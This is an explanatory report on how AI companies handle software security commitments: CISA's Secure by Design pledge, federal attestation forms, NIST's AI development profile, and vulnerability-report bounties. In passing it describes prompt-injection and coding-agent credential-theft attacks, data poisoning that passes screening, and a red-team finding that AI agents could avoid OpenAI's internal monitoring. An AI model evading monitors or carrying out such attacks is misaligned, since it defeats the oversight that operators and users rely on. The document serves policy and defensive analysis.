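According to CISA, the first 68 signers included Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and IBM, which all sell access to AI models, and Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. HiddenLayer and Lasso Security, which sell protection for AI systems, also signed. Six months later there were 248 signers. A 267-name version of CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* added Salesforce, Palantir and the AI security company Protect AI, but did not include OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, NVIDIA or Hugging Face.

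By July 2026 CISA listed 367 signers, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026), a blog post by a firm that sells security reviews of software suppliers. Any of the five could be among the last hundred to sign. Staying off the list doesn't show that a company's security is worse, and OpenAI and Anthropic already have disclosure policies. Both also signed a 2026 open letter, led by OpenAI, that called for a worldwide surge in cyber defense, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge*. But the letter asks everyone to do more, which makes it easier to sign than the CISA pledge, which lists goals for a signer's own products.

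The program lost its leaders in 2025. Cable left at the end of the Biden administration, and the other two senior advisers, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, resigned that spring. A person familiar with the program told Cybersecurity Dive that CISA might renew the pledge but deprive it of resources, "essentially shuttering it".

That prediction was roughly right. The list of signers kept growing. In July 2026, a senior CISA official said the agency's new guidance on disclosure programs supported the Secure by Design initiative (Jamison 2026, *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*). But the goals are the same seven as in 2024, although Cable had expected CISA to add requirements in the second year. CISA was still recovering from deep staff cuts when it published a new four-year strategy on October 26, 2026 (Geller 2026, *CISA promises proactive defense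 in new strategic plan*). It gave itself 60 days to review its current services and 180 days to publish an implementation plan (GitLab, *What CISA's new cyber strategy means for how you ship software*). The pledge's future may depend on that review, which should end around Christmas.

Lord and Zabierek have started a nonprofit, the Software Safety Institute. One of its aims is to measure the state of software security (Zabierek and Lord, 2026). It could eventually do the independent review that Cable wanted, but it opened only in November and is still asking for donations.

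### The seven goals, applied to an AI company

Suppose the AI company that rents a model to the bank signs the pledge. The company also makes a coding agent that customers install and offers a smaller model for download.

The company would have to get more of its customers to use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. That would protect the bank staff's accounts and any conversations stored in them. But the bank's assistant connects to the model with an API key, a secret string that a program presents instead of logging in, so it never reaches a second login step. Agents also use tokens that remain valid after a person logs in. Aonan Guan's attack on coding agents stole credentials of this kind, so multi-factor authentication for every user would not have stopped it.

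CISA's goal on default passwords is a poor fit for the software around models, where the usual problem is having no password. CISA defines default passwords as "universally-shared passwords that are present by default across a product", and suggests that makers publish how many of their products have them. Ray, which left its login off by default, would not be counted, so a maker could report full success on this goal even if strangers were running jobs on its customers' machines.

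The pledge's most useful goal for model files is reducing a whole class of vulnerability. Signers choose the class, and CISA's examples include SQL injection. Google described in its progress report how it dealt with SQL injection. Its programmers used to pass each database query as plain text, so any of them could include untrusted input by mistake. Google changed the interface to accept only a special type of text that safe building blocks produce, so code that passes anything else fails to compile. Google reported no SQL injection vulnerabilities in the hundreds of applications on its main shared databases over the following decade.

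The safetensors file format works on the same principle, since it isn't designed to store executable code. An AI company could promise to publish its weights only in such formats and to remove unrestricted pickle loading from its software. Anyone could then check by looking at the files and the code.

Nobody has an equivalent defense for prompt injection, because a language model's input lacks the fixed grammar that let Google separate commands from data in database queries. A company can still make attacks succeed less often or limit what an agent can do when one succeeds. CISA's wording, "a significant measurable reduction in the prevalence" of a class, could cover these measures if the company published attack success rates. But signers pick the class, so an AI company can instead fix the script injection bugs on its website and report success without mentioning prompt injection.

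The pledge's goal for security patches is to get more customers to install them. The company meets this almost automatically for the hosted model because it patches its own servers, which CISA lists as a good approach. It can turn on automatic updates for the coding agent, although customers who pin a version will opt out. CISA also suggests publishing the share of users on each version, but the company can't do this for the downloadable model because it doesn't know who still runs an old copy. CISA's advice on old products is easier to apply to machine learning. It asks makers to state at the time of sale how long they will support a product, and to help customers move when support ends. Knowing the retirement date in advance gives a customer such as a bank time to test the next model.

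### Disclosure policies, CVE records and logs

The disclosure goal is the most definite, because it requires a company to publish a VDP within a year. The policy must authorize the public to test the company's products, provide a clear way to report vulnerabilities, allow public disclosure in line with accepted practice, and promise not to pursue legal action against people who try in good faith to follow it. More than a third of the AI vendors that Piao and colleagues studied had no channel for reports, so companies like those would have to create one if they signed.

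CISA does not say whether a model's behavior counts as part of the product or whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability. An AI company could publish a policy that covers its website and API, exclude the model's outputs, and still satisfy the pledge's wording. The promise not to pursue legal action does not rule out suspending a researcher's account. If CISA did count jailbreaks as vulnerabilities, the requirement to allow public disclosure would conflict with the non-disclosure agreement for Anthropic's biology bounty.

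The CVE goal requires every record to correctly state the root cause, as a CWE type, and the affected product, in Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), a standard naming scheme that lets scanners match a record to installed software. The company must also promptly issue records for, at minimum, critical or high-impact vulnerabilities that customers have to act on or that attackers are already exploiting. What this requires depends on which of the company's products is at fault.

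| Where the flaw is | Does the goal require a CVE record? |
|---|---|
| Coding agent that customers install | Yes, if the impact is high, because customers must update |
| Hosted model or its filters | Only if the impact is high and attackers have used the flaw |
| Weights that customers downloaded | Yes, if the fault counts as a vulnerability and the impact is high, since customers must replace the file |

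Most repairs to a hosted model therefore need no public record. The company can add a filter or retrain the model without telling anyone, and the bank may notice only that its assistant behaves differently. The exception for exploited flaws applies wherever the product runs. If thieves use hidden text in emails to steal customers' data through the hosted assistant, the pledge calls for a public record even though the bank has nothing to install. But the company must first discover the attack, and it has little incentive to look hard.

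The goal also covers vulnerabilities that the company's own staff find. OpenAI's CVE policy requires an outside report, so OpenAI would have to change it to meet the goal. Cable said that some signers, including Microsoft, had gone further than the goal and committed to issuing records for vulnerabilities in their cloud products. Google and GitHub, however, had both already signed when they fixed the coding-agent flaws that Guan reported, and neither issued CVE numbers for them. Google's agent ran in customers' own automated jobs, so the goal probably called for a record if Google considered the flaw serious, but nobody at CISA was checking.

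Even a willing company would struggle to fill in the CPE field accurately for downloaded weights. It can name its own model and version, but not the copy that the bank's contractor fine-tuned and renamed. Inaccurate fields are already a problem for ordinary software. Zabierek and Lord argue that the US vulnerability database has problems mainly because nobody holds the people who create records accountable for their quality, and they want software makers to take responsibility for it.

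The pledge's last goal is to give customers better evidence of intrusions. CISA's examples are logs of sign-ins, changes to settings and access to data, which a cloud company might keep for six months at no extra charge. These logs help when an intruder logs in with a stolen password. In a prompt injection, the agent reads the data and sends it out using permissions that the customer gave it, so the sign-in log looks normal. To reconstruct the attack, the customer would need to know what the agent had read, which tools it called and what it sent to each one.

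Such records are sensitive because the bank's customers type private matters into the assistant, and some organizations want the AI company to store nothing. To reduce the conflict, the company could keep the list of tool calls for months but the full text for only a few days, with a note of which email or web page each piece came from. It could also send the logs to the bank and let the bank decide. The goal requires neither, and a company could meet it by keeping a longer history of password changes.

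### What signers measured

SiliconANGLE's *Google highlights seven key security goals* (2024) dates Google's progress report to October 22, 2024, less than six months after Google signed the pledge. Since 2021, Google had automatically enrolled more than 400 million consumer accounts in multi-factor authentication. Hundreds of complex web applications built on its hardened tools had together averaged less than one report a year of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker injects a script into a web page. The share of Android vulnerabilities caused by memory-handling mistakes fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024.

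These results are substantial and quantified, but most of the work predates the pledge. Google says the paper focuses on what it had accomplished over two decades. The paper has sections on Chrome, Android, smart-home devices and Fitbit trackers, but none on Gemini or any other AI model.

Microsoft reported in 2025 that it had made multi-factor authentication mandatory for the administration pages of its cloud service, and that almost half of the people who contribute code on GitHub, which it owns, had turned it on. A new way of updating Windows 11 cut required restarts from 12 a year to four, and Microsoft credited it with reducing the time customers took to adopt security updates by 60%. GitHub also extended a scanning tool to the automated jobs in which coding agents often run. Its researchers used the tool to help secure these jobs in more than 75 projects and disclosed over 90 vulnerabilities.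 The scanning work is the closest the report comes to machine learning, since it includes no measurements of Copilot or Microsoft's AI models.

The report also contains a mistake that a lack of verification allowed. Microsoft says its machine-readable CSAF files give people a channel for reporting vulnerabilities and authorize public testing. CSAF is a format that software makers use to publish advisories, so it can't do either. Microsoft does have a reporting channel, so the mistake probably doesn't hide a failure, but an outside reviewer would have asked for the right document.

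Sophos, a security company, made a more modest claim in July 2025. It wrote that it had made progress on all seven goals but had not fully met all of them, according to Bright Defense. Such candor is useful to buyers, and the pledge's loose wording allows it.

Cable counted about 15 concrete reports at the six-month mark, before any signer's year was up. A version of CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* page that postdates Microsoft's report linked to only ten companies. Google was not among them, although it had published more than most. Customers therefore can't take a company's absence from the page as proof that it did nothing, which weakens Cable's plan to treat silence as a sign of inaction.

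### What no goal covers

All seven goals concern the product that a customer receives. Much of what can go wrong with a model happens before then.

Signers promise nothing about where their training data came from, who could have altered it, or what they will do if someone reports poisoned text. The pledge also omits model weights. The logging goal would not help if an intruder copied or changed them on the company's own servers, because it concerns evidence that customers can gather about intrusions affecting the products they use. No goal covers the computers and accounts staff use to write code and train models, though Google voluntarily reported that all its staff must use a physical security key to log in.

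The Secure by Design pledge covers model behavior only if the signer chooses to include it. A company can meet all seven goals with a chatbot that anyone can jailbreak or a hiring model that favors one group.

Consumer products are outside the pledge's scope, although CISA welcomes progress on them. The same model may serve both a business account and a free consumer app, but the pledge applies only to the business account. This exclusion matters little for ordinary enterprise software, but much of the public uses AI through consumer chatbots.

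In July 2026, two nonprofits that publish security practices, CIS and SAFECode (2026), revised their guide to assessing software makers and added advice for companies whose applications include AI. Assessors can use the guide to request evidence, but it does not require companies to promise anything.

### An illustration of added goals

Cable said CISA could track some goals through public data, such as whether CVE records have the right fields. For others, such as default passwords, it had to rely on companies' own reports. Goals for machine learning would be more credible if outsiders could check them without the company's help. The draft below is an illustration that neither CISA nor any company has proposed.

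| Area | Goal within one year of signing | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure policy | State whether prompt injection, jailbreaks and leaks of training data are in scope, give a channel for each, and promise not to suspend good-faith testers | Read the policy, send a genuine report and time the reply |
| Hosted changes | Publish a dated notice within 30 days of fixing a serious flaw in a hosted model, filter or agent | Compare the notices with the flaws that researchers later publish |
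| Model files | Release weights only in formats that cannot run code, and turn off unsafe loading by default | Inspect the files, then install the software and try to load a harmless test pickle |
| Prompt injection | Publish the success rate and number of trials for each agent release on a public set of attacks | Rerun the attacks |
| Agent logs | Give customers six months of tool calls, with the source of the text the model had read, at no extra charge | Open an account, plant a harmless instruction and look for it in the log |
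| Weights and data | Publish a signed fingerprint of each downloadable model and name its parent model and main datasets | Recompute the fingerprint and look for missing entries |

A researcher could check the prompt injection goal by rerunning the company's attacks on the same release. Suppose the company reports five leaks in 500 trials, a rate of 1% with a Wilson interval of about 0.4% to 2.3%. The researcher gets 25 leaks in 500, with an interval of about 3.4% to 7.3%. The intervals do not overlap, so chance is a poor explanation. The company would have to say whether its figure was wrong, the hosted model behind the agent had changed, or the researcher's set-up differed.

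A company could also train its agent to resist only the public attacks, so someone independent would need to add new attacks regularly and keep some private until after each test.

The goal for weights and data is the weakest in the draft, since a poisoned model can have a valid fingerprint. An outsider can see that a list of datasets exists but usually can't tell whether it is complete. The development environment has no row because outsiders can't see into it, so a buyer has to rely on an auditor or on the company's own signed statement. The US government's attestation form for software suppliers takes this approach.

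## What would self-attestation show about a training pipeline?

The US government began asking software sellers for signed statements after the SolarWinds attack of 2020, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified*. Intruders had planted malicious code in SolarWinds' software updates, which the company then sent to customers, including federal agencies. Customers could not easily notice the tampering because it took place on the systems where the company built its software. Tampering with a model's training data or weights would be at least as hard for a customer to see.

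### What the federal form asked

In September 2022 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told federal agencies to use only software whose makers attested to secure development practices. *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (memorandum M-22-18) took those practices from NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF). Version 1.1 lists 42 tasks, from training staff to fixing vulnerabilities after release.

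CISA finished the form in March 2024, 18 months after the memorandum. *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (CISA, 2024) required the signature of the chief executive or an employee with authority to bind the company. The signer attested that the company built its software in secure environments, which it kept separate, monitored and protected with multi-factor authentication. The company had to make a good-faith effort to check its own code and outside components for security problems, and keep records of where both came from "to the greatest extent feasible". It also had to look for vulnerabilities before each release and run a vulnerability disclosure program that dealt with reports promptly.

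These statements draw on 31 of the SSDF's 42 tasks. The other 11 include training staff, working out likely attacks while designing a product, and tracing vulnerabilities to their root causes.

A willfully false statement on the form could be a federal crime, while a company that ignores CISA's voluntary pledge risks only embarrassment. But the signer attested only to the best of their knowledge, and phrases such as "good-faith effort" would make a willfully false statement hard to prove. A company that lacked some of the practices could still sell to an agency if it named the missing practices, described what it did instead and submitted a plan for improvement, though the agency then needed OMB's permission to keep using the software. A company could also submit an assessment from an approved outside assessor instead of signing the form.

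The public can't tell which AI companies signed the attestation forms. CISA opened an online repository for them, the *Repository for Software Attestation and Artifacts (RSAA)*, in March 2024, but the government's data catalogue marks it as non-public. Companies were free to publish their own forms.

The memorandum's definition of software included cloud services, so a hosted model sold to an agency would probably have needed a form. The form allowed company-wide attestation, which let one signature cover the model, the coding agent and the billing website. The form excluded third-party components and software that anyone can obtain free of charge. A contractor that sold an agency an assistant built on a rented model therefore attested to its own code and to how it handled outside components, but not to how the AI company had trained the model. No form was needed if agency staff downloaded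 a free model. The form's four statements don't mention training data or weights.

### Why OMB withdrew it

MeriTalk reported that agencies had six months from the form's completion to start collecting it for all third-party software. The full requirement had therefore lasted about 16 months when OMB withdrew it on January 23, 2026, in memorandum M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*. OMB's director, Russell Vought, called the process "unproven and burdensome" and wrote that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security, kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs, and ignored the threat from insecure hardware.

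Each agency now sets its own policy according to the risks it faces. It must still keep an inventory of its software and hardware, and may ask suppliers for the old form. Covington lawyers wrote in Inside Government Contracts that it was uncertain whether, and how quickly, agencies would develop their own processes.

SAFECode, the industry group that helped write the guide to assessing software makers, replied that the form was not especially burdensome, because a company with a mature security program already produces records of what it does and would only have to state that it followed the listed practices. SAFECode's main concern had been that the form covered only part of the SSDF. It also liked having one form for the whole government, because separate requirements from each agency would take time that suppliers could spend making their software more secure.

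SAFECode's argument about the paperwork is persuasive, since CISA estimated that each form would take three hours and 20 minutes. A small supplier without a security program would have had much more work to do, but the requirement was meant to make suppliers do that work. Vought's criticism that the process was "unproven" is harder to rebut. SAFECode offered no evidence that signed forms had made software safer, OMB offered none that they hadn't, and nobody has tested the replacement.

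### NIST's additions for AI

Four months after CISA finished the form, NIST published *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), which could have been used to extend the form to models. It adapted version 1.1 of the SSDF to AI model development and added six tasks.

Four of the new tasks concern the data that developers use to train, test and adjust a model. Developers should check this data for signs of poisoning and tampering before using it. They should track where it came from and who has changed it, and note any data of unknown origin. They should include examples of attacks in training and testing, and protect the data from unauthorized access and changes. The other two tasks are to protect the weights in the same way and to monitor development systems continuously for suspicious activity.

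Booth and colleagues also added advice to existing tasks. Disclosure policies should cover vulnerabilities in models, and companies should tell a model's users how to report problems. Neither CISA's pledge nor its form explicitly included this advice. Companies should also decide, before a serious report arrives, when they would stop using a model or return to an earlier version.

Some of the priorities are questionable. Booth and colleagues only suggest that developers consider safer ways of storing models, under a task they rate as low priority. Yet replacing pickle with a safer format is one of the easiest repairs in the pipeline.

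The profile is voluntary and limited to cybersecurity. It covers development but not how customers run a finished model. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had commissioned it, but NIST still presented the profile as final on its *Secure Software Development Framework* project page in May 2026.

NIST is revising the SSDF. In December 2025, the draft *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) proposed new practices for continuous improvement and reliable updates, and removed the appendix that tied the SSDF to the executive order behind the attestation form. Its list of changes includes no AI-specific tasks, so the profile would remain a separate document. NIST planned to finish the revision by March 31, 2026, but in April the draft was still the newest item on its SSDF news list.

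### A sample attestation for a model

Suppose the bank asks the AI company to sign a statement about the model the bank rents and the smaller model the company offers for download. The illustrative wording below is loosely based on NIST's profile.

| Line | What the company signs |
|---|---|
| Data provenance | We record where our training data came from, mark data of unknown origin, and screen all of it before use |
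| Access to weights | Only approved staff and systems can use the weights, and no one can copy them without a second person's approval |
| Separated environments | We train, test and release models on separate systems, and no single account can make changes on more than one |
| Signed model files | We sign every model file we release, including updates |
| List of components | For each release, we keep a current list of the software, parent models and datasets that went into it |

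The federal form asked for separated environments in nearly these terms, and for records of software components. It had nothing on data or weights.

The best evidence of data provenance would be a register that lists, for each dataset, its source, the date the company copied it, the screening it went through and its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The bank's auditor could pick entries at random, have the company recompute the hashes and check that they match the register.

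Even a complete register may give the bank little information about individual documents. An entry for a copy of the public web may correctly give the date and the hash, but the company won't know who edited each page before it made the copy. It is also easy to overstate how much screening catches. Suppose an attacker has planted 250 documents in a set of 10 million, and the company's staff read a random sample of 10,000. The chance that they find even one planted document is about 22%. Automated filters can read everything, but they catch only what someone designed them to recognize. The bank should therefore ask what the screening looked for and how much of a deliberately planted test set it caught.

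To show how it controls access to model weights, the company could provide a list of the people and systems with access, several months of access logs, and records of approvals by a second person. A staged theft, in which hired outsiders use an ordinary employee's account to try to get a copy out, would be stronger evidence because logs cover only the routes that someone thought to log.

A one-sentence statement about access also covers many separate controls. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 security controls to protect weights from organized criminals and insiders, and its researchers think a company could put them in place within six to 12 months. A company that had adopted a tenth of them might honestly sign the line above. The bank would learn more if the company listed which of the 262 it had adopted, and an auditor could then check a sample.

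Evidence that the testing and training environments are separate consists of the configuration of the networks and accounts, along with the results of a test in which someone with access to the testing systems tries to reach the training systems. Diagrams alone are weak evidence because they show how the engineers meant to build the network, which may differ from how it was built.

Many developers train on rented computers, so the data center's operator controls part of the separation. According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, NIST's 2026 draft on AI data center security treats security as a responsibility shared by operators, tenants and model owners, with more emphasis on the operators. A developer can't honestly attest to controls it doesn't run, so it would need to attach a statement from the operator.

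**Signed model files.** To sign a file, the company computes its hash and processes the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature was made with the secret key and that the file has not changed since. The bank's contractor can check this before loading the downloadable model, without taking the company's word for it. The main remaining question is how the company guards the secret key, because a thief could use it to sign a doctored model.

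Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the company's signature no longer matches the contractor's copy. The contractor has to sign the new file and record the hash of the model it started from. The bank never receives a file for the hosted model, so it can't check the signature and has to trust that the model answering its customers is the one the company signed.

**List of components.** A list of the components in ordinary software is called a software bill of materials. M-22-18 let agencies demand one, and M-26-05 still lets them require it by contract. For cloud platforms, the contract should call for a list of what is running in production. NIST's profile extends the idea to the libraries, frameworks and pipelines behind a model. The list itself is the evidence. Preferably, the build system generates it with each build, since a list typed by hand soon goes out of date.

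The bank could search the list for vLLM on the day vLLM publishes an advisory. The search would miss copied code, however, such as the file that SGLang's developers adapted from vLLM. If the list also included parent models, the bank could see that its contractor's renamed copy descends from a poisoned base model.

### What a true statement leaves open

All five lines could be true of a model that behaves badly. They describe what the company did, and careful file handling doesn't reliably produce a well-behaved model. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

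Evidence about process is more informative for ordinary software, where a rule can sometimes make a mistake impossible. Google's programmers cannot compile a database query from untrusted text, so proof that they use the required tools is also good evidence about the finished program. No comparable rule exists for training. Booth and colleagues describe model development as "still much more of an art than an exact science" and acknowledge that some models may be too complex to inspect thoroughly. To learn how often hidden instructions fool its assistant, the bank needs someone to attack the assistant and count the successful attacks.

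The statements are more useful after someone reports a flaw. Nobody could tell which stage of training had caused the bias in the DistilBERT film-review model. A developer with a dataset register and stored copies could search each source, retrain on a cleaned version and see whether the bias went away. Booth and colleagues note that reviewing the data afterwards can help identify some root causes. The developer could also use provenance records to find which of its other models were trained on the same data and might need the same repair.

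The bank could therefore reasonably take the attestation as evidence that outsiders are less likely to have tampered with the model and that an investigation would be faster if something went wrong. It should not conclude that the model has no planted behavior or is hard to jailbreak.

### Signatures, automatic records and outside assessors

An employee of the AI company could swap a dataset the night before a training run without the knowledge of the chief executive, who signed the attestation months earlier. The chief executive would still have signed honestly, and the bank would have no reason to doubt the attestation.

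An automatic record could expose a swap of the training data. As each run finishes, the training system signs a record of the hashes of the data, the code and the resulting weights, using a key that the people running the training can't use. Anyone who compares the data's hash with the approved one will see that they differ. The record for the next stage, such as fine-tuning, lists the hash of the finished weights as an input, so an auditor can trace a released model back through every step. Booth and colleagues suggest using Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an existing standard for such records in ordinary software.

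Someone still has to make the comparison, and an intruder who controls the signing system can sign anything. The record would not help if the poisoned text was already in the approved dataset, because the hashes would match. An outsider can check some ordinary software by rebuilding it from its source code and seeing whether the result is identical, but retraining a large model costs far too much and would rarely produce exactly the same weights.

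Even so, these records would have been a better basis for the federal scheme than signatures alone. A commentary published by Federal News Network argued that OMB should judge the scheme by how many government requests for proposals asked for specific provenance data, rather than by how many forms companies submitted. It considered the data easy to supply because a company that follows the SSDF should already have it. That is more plausible for code than for training data, some of which has no known origin.

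Outside assessors can find things that no one wrote down. The federal scheme accepted their assessments in place of the signature, but told agencies to keep the assessments from the public. In late 2026 the two largest American AI developers went further. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

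In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which test models or study their inner workings. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

In an earlier test at OpenAI, two researchers, one from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent three weeks examining how the company monitored the AI agents it used internally. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reported several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. It also reported that, when the testing began, OpenAI did not monitor reinforcement learning runs, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable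 models. A signed statement from OpenAI that it monitored its internal agents could have been true without revealing these gaps.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is generous, because METR's staff are there by Anthropic's agreement rather than by law. Until Illinois starts requiring annual audits of large developers in 2028, a company can largely choose who inspects it and what they inspect. Six people also can't inspect every dataset, and the groups at both companies specialize in how models behave. Checking access logs and signing keys is closer to what security firms do when they assess cloud services for the government, so a full check of the five lines would probably need both kinds of assessor.

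Redactions limit what customers can learn from the reports. Some are necessary, since a description of how a company guards its weights would help a thief. But a customer can't tell whether a redacted passage concerned a trade secret or an unrepaired weakness. Assessors could reduce this doubt by stating how many passages the company removed and whether any of them would change the report's conclusions.

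## What have AI companies promised about vulnerability reports, and have they kept it?

The federal attestation form asked software makers to run a disclosure program but did not mention models, while several AI companies had already made a promise that did. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, the fourth of which concerned flaws found by outsiders. Eight more companies, including NVIDIA, Salesforce and Stability AI, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

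### Two loosely worded requests

The fourth commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is to encourage "third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities". Signers recognize that AI systems may still have weaknesses after thorough testing. They commit either to reward outsiders who responsibly disclose weaknesses such as unsafe behavior, through a bounty, contest or prize, or to extend the bug bounties they already run to their AI systems.

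The alternative, adding AI products to an existing bounty, is much easier to meet. Most existing bounties paid for ways to break into a company's systems or reach other people's data, so a company could keep the promise by adding its chatbot to the list of eligible products, even if the rules excluded jailbreaks, bias and invented answers. Meta signed in 2023, and in June 2026 its bounty for Meta AI still covered only privacy and security issues, such as extracting training data, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Those rules offered no reward for getting Meta AI to explain how to build a weapon, yet Meta met the wording of its commitment.

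The commitment also applies only to "systems within scope". In July 2023 that meant models more powerful overall than any then released, so OpenAI could have left GPT-4 out of its bounty. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model. The commitment does not require a company to reply to a report, fix the flaw, protect the finder from a lawsuit or let the finder publish. The White House's September fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), words the promise even more loosely, as "facilitating third-party discovery and reporting of vulnerabilities". A company could arguably meet that wording by providing an email address for reports.

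Before its AI safety summit in November 2023, the UK government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies and offered a guide to what these might contain, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. The guide recommends "clear, user-friendly, and publicly described processes for receiving model vulnerability reports", modeled on the ones companies already use for software. It adds that these policies must "function effectively".

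According to the guide, a company's process "could accept reports on any class of model vulnerabilities", which leaves the choice to the company. The guide lists eight classes: jailbreaks, prompt injection, privacy attacks, ways to misuse a model that the company has not yet addressed, behavior that departs from what users want, data poisoning, bias, and poor performance, such as a healthcare chatbot that gives patients wrong information. This list is far broader than the White House text and would cover most of what Cattell and colleagues call flaws.

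The UK government doubted that bounties would work well for models, because there may be no known fix for a model's weakness and it is hard to define in advance what counts as one. It also thought that public reporting might not be justified if a flaw would take very long to fix or could not be fixed. That is reasonable for a jailbreak that yields weapon instructions, but it is a poor rule for prompt injection, where a warning lets customers cut an agent's permissions. The guide's section on security mentions a legal safe harbor, but only for security researchers.

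Each company wrote its own answer to the UK. In *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, Anthropic said it was piloting a disclosure process with other AI labs, and committed to experimenting with such processes and sharing what it learned with governments and other labs. This was an honest answer when good practice was not yet established, but outsiders would struggle to show that Anthropic had broken its promise.

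After OpenAI and Anthropic opened bounty programs for ways to bypass their safeguards, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute said such programs could be a useful strategy, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

### Sending a report to see who answers

In February 2024 Adam Jones, writing in a personal capacity, looked up how the signers accepted vulnerability reports and tested the process by sending them reports. *How are voluntary commitments on vulnerability reporting* scores each company out of 20 on how it handles both ordinary security vulnerabilities and the model vulnerabilities that the UK guide describes.

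Google and NVIDIA each scored 20. Microsoft and Google DeepMind, which Jones scored separately from Google, each got 18. Anthropic got 13, OpenAI 12 and Stability AI 1. The 16 scores averaged about 11. A company that only listed a contact email and answered the messages would have scored 17 and finished in the top five.

Jones found every company's press contact within minutes, and each was a simple email address, so the difficulty of providing a contact does not explain the low scores. Companies handled security reports better than reports about models, perhaps because they had more practice with them or took them more seriously. Companies that used one procedure for both did better overall, which makes sense because a finder may not be able to tell whether a prompt injection counts as a security problem.

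This was one person's correspondence in one month, and several of the programs have changed since. A polite reply to a test message is also weak evidence of how a company would treat a serious flaw that was expensive to fix. Jones didn't track whether companies paid for reports, the main element of the White House commitment, so his scores are a better test of the UK's request for processes that function effectively.

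### Scoring what companies publish

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments on whether they had kept them. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They counted only what a company had itself published by December 31, 2024, and used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments were vague.

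The average score across all the commitments was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Third-party reporting averaged 34.4%, and only the security of model weights scored lower. Eight companies scored zero on third-party reporting: Apple, Cohere, IBM, NVIDIA, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Wang and colleagues found these zeros especially surprising because a company that pays for reports normally wants people to know that it does.

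A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence, so some companies that scored zero may have run private programs. They did not simply accept a company's word. Salesforce, for example, cited its bug bounty as proof that it was keeping the promise but never said that the bounty covered its AI systems.

The 34.4% score also reflects a stricter standard than the commitment itself. Wang and colleagues gave one point for a new bounty, contest or prize and another for adding AI systems to an existing program, but the White House had asked for only one or the other. Adobe, for instance, met the commitment by extending its bounty to Firefly, its image generator, but it was one of five companies that earned only one point. Three companies (Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI) earned both. If either point is enough, as the wording implies, eight of the 16 companies kept the promise on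 the public evidence and eight did not.

The two studies sometimes disagree sharply about the same company.

| Company | Jones's score for the reporting process, February 2024 | Wang and colleagues' score for third-party reporting, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 20 of 20 | 0% |
| Google | 20 of 20 | 50% |
| Microsoft | 18 of 20 | 100% |
| Anthropic | 13 of 20 | 100% |
| OpenAI | 12 of 20 | 100% |
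| Salesforce | 9 of 20 | 0% |
| Stability AI | 1 of 20 | 0% |

According to Jones, NVIDIA had an exceptionally clear contact point for model vulnerabilities, but Wang and colleagues found no bounty that covered its AI systems. NVIDIA had therefore arguably broken its promise to the White House, despite running one of the best reporting processes in the industry. Anthropic and OpenAI offered payment but were harder to reach. Payment encourages more people to look for flaws, while a working inbox matters more to someone who has already found one. The White House asked only for payment, so NVIDIA's clear contact point did not count toward its commitment.

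Neither study can show whether the promises caused any of this behavior. The gaps extended beyond the signers, since Piao and colleagues found that more than a third of 264 AI vendors had no channel for vulnerability reports in 2025.

### The picture in mid-2026

The Future of Life Institute's index is the newest broad assessment. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven independent experts then graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

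Bounties are one of six risk assessment indicators, and reviewers could weigh the six as they liked, so no company has a grade for bounties alone. The evidence the reviewers received is more useful than the grades.

| Company | Which reports about its models the bounty covered | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Jailbreaks of its biology safeguards, in a private program | $35,000 |
| OpenAI | Jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 on biology questions, from April 23 to June 22, 2026 | $25,000 |
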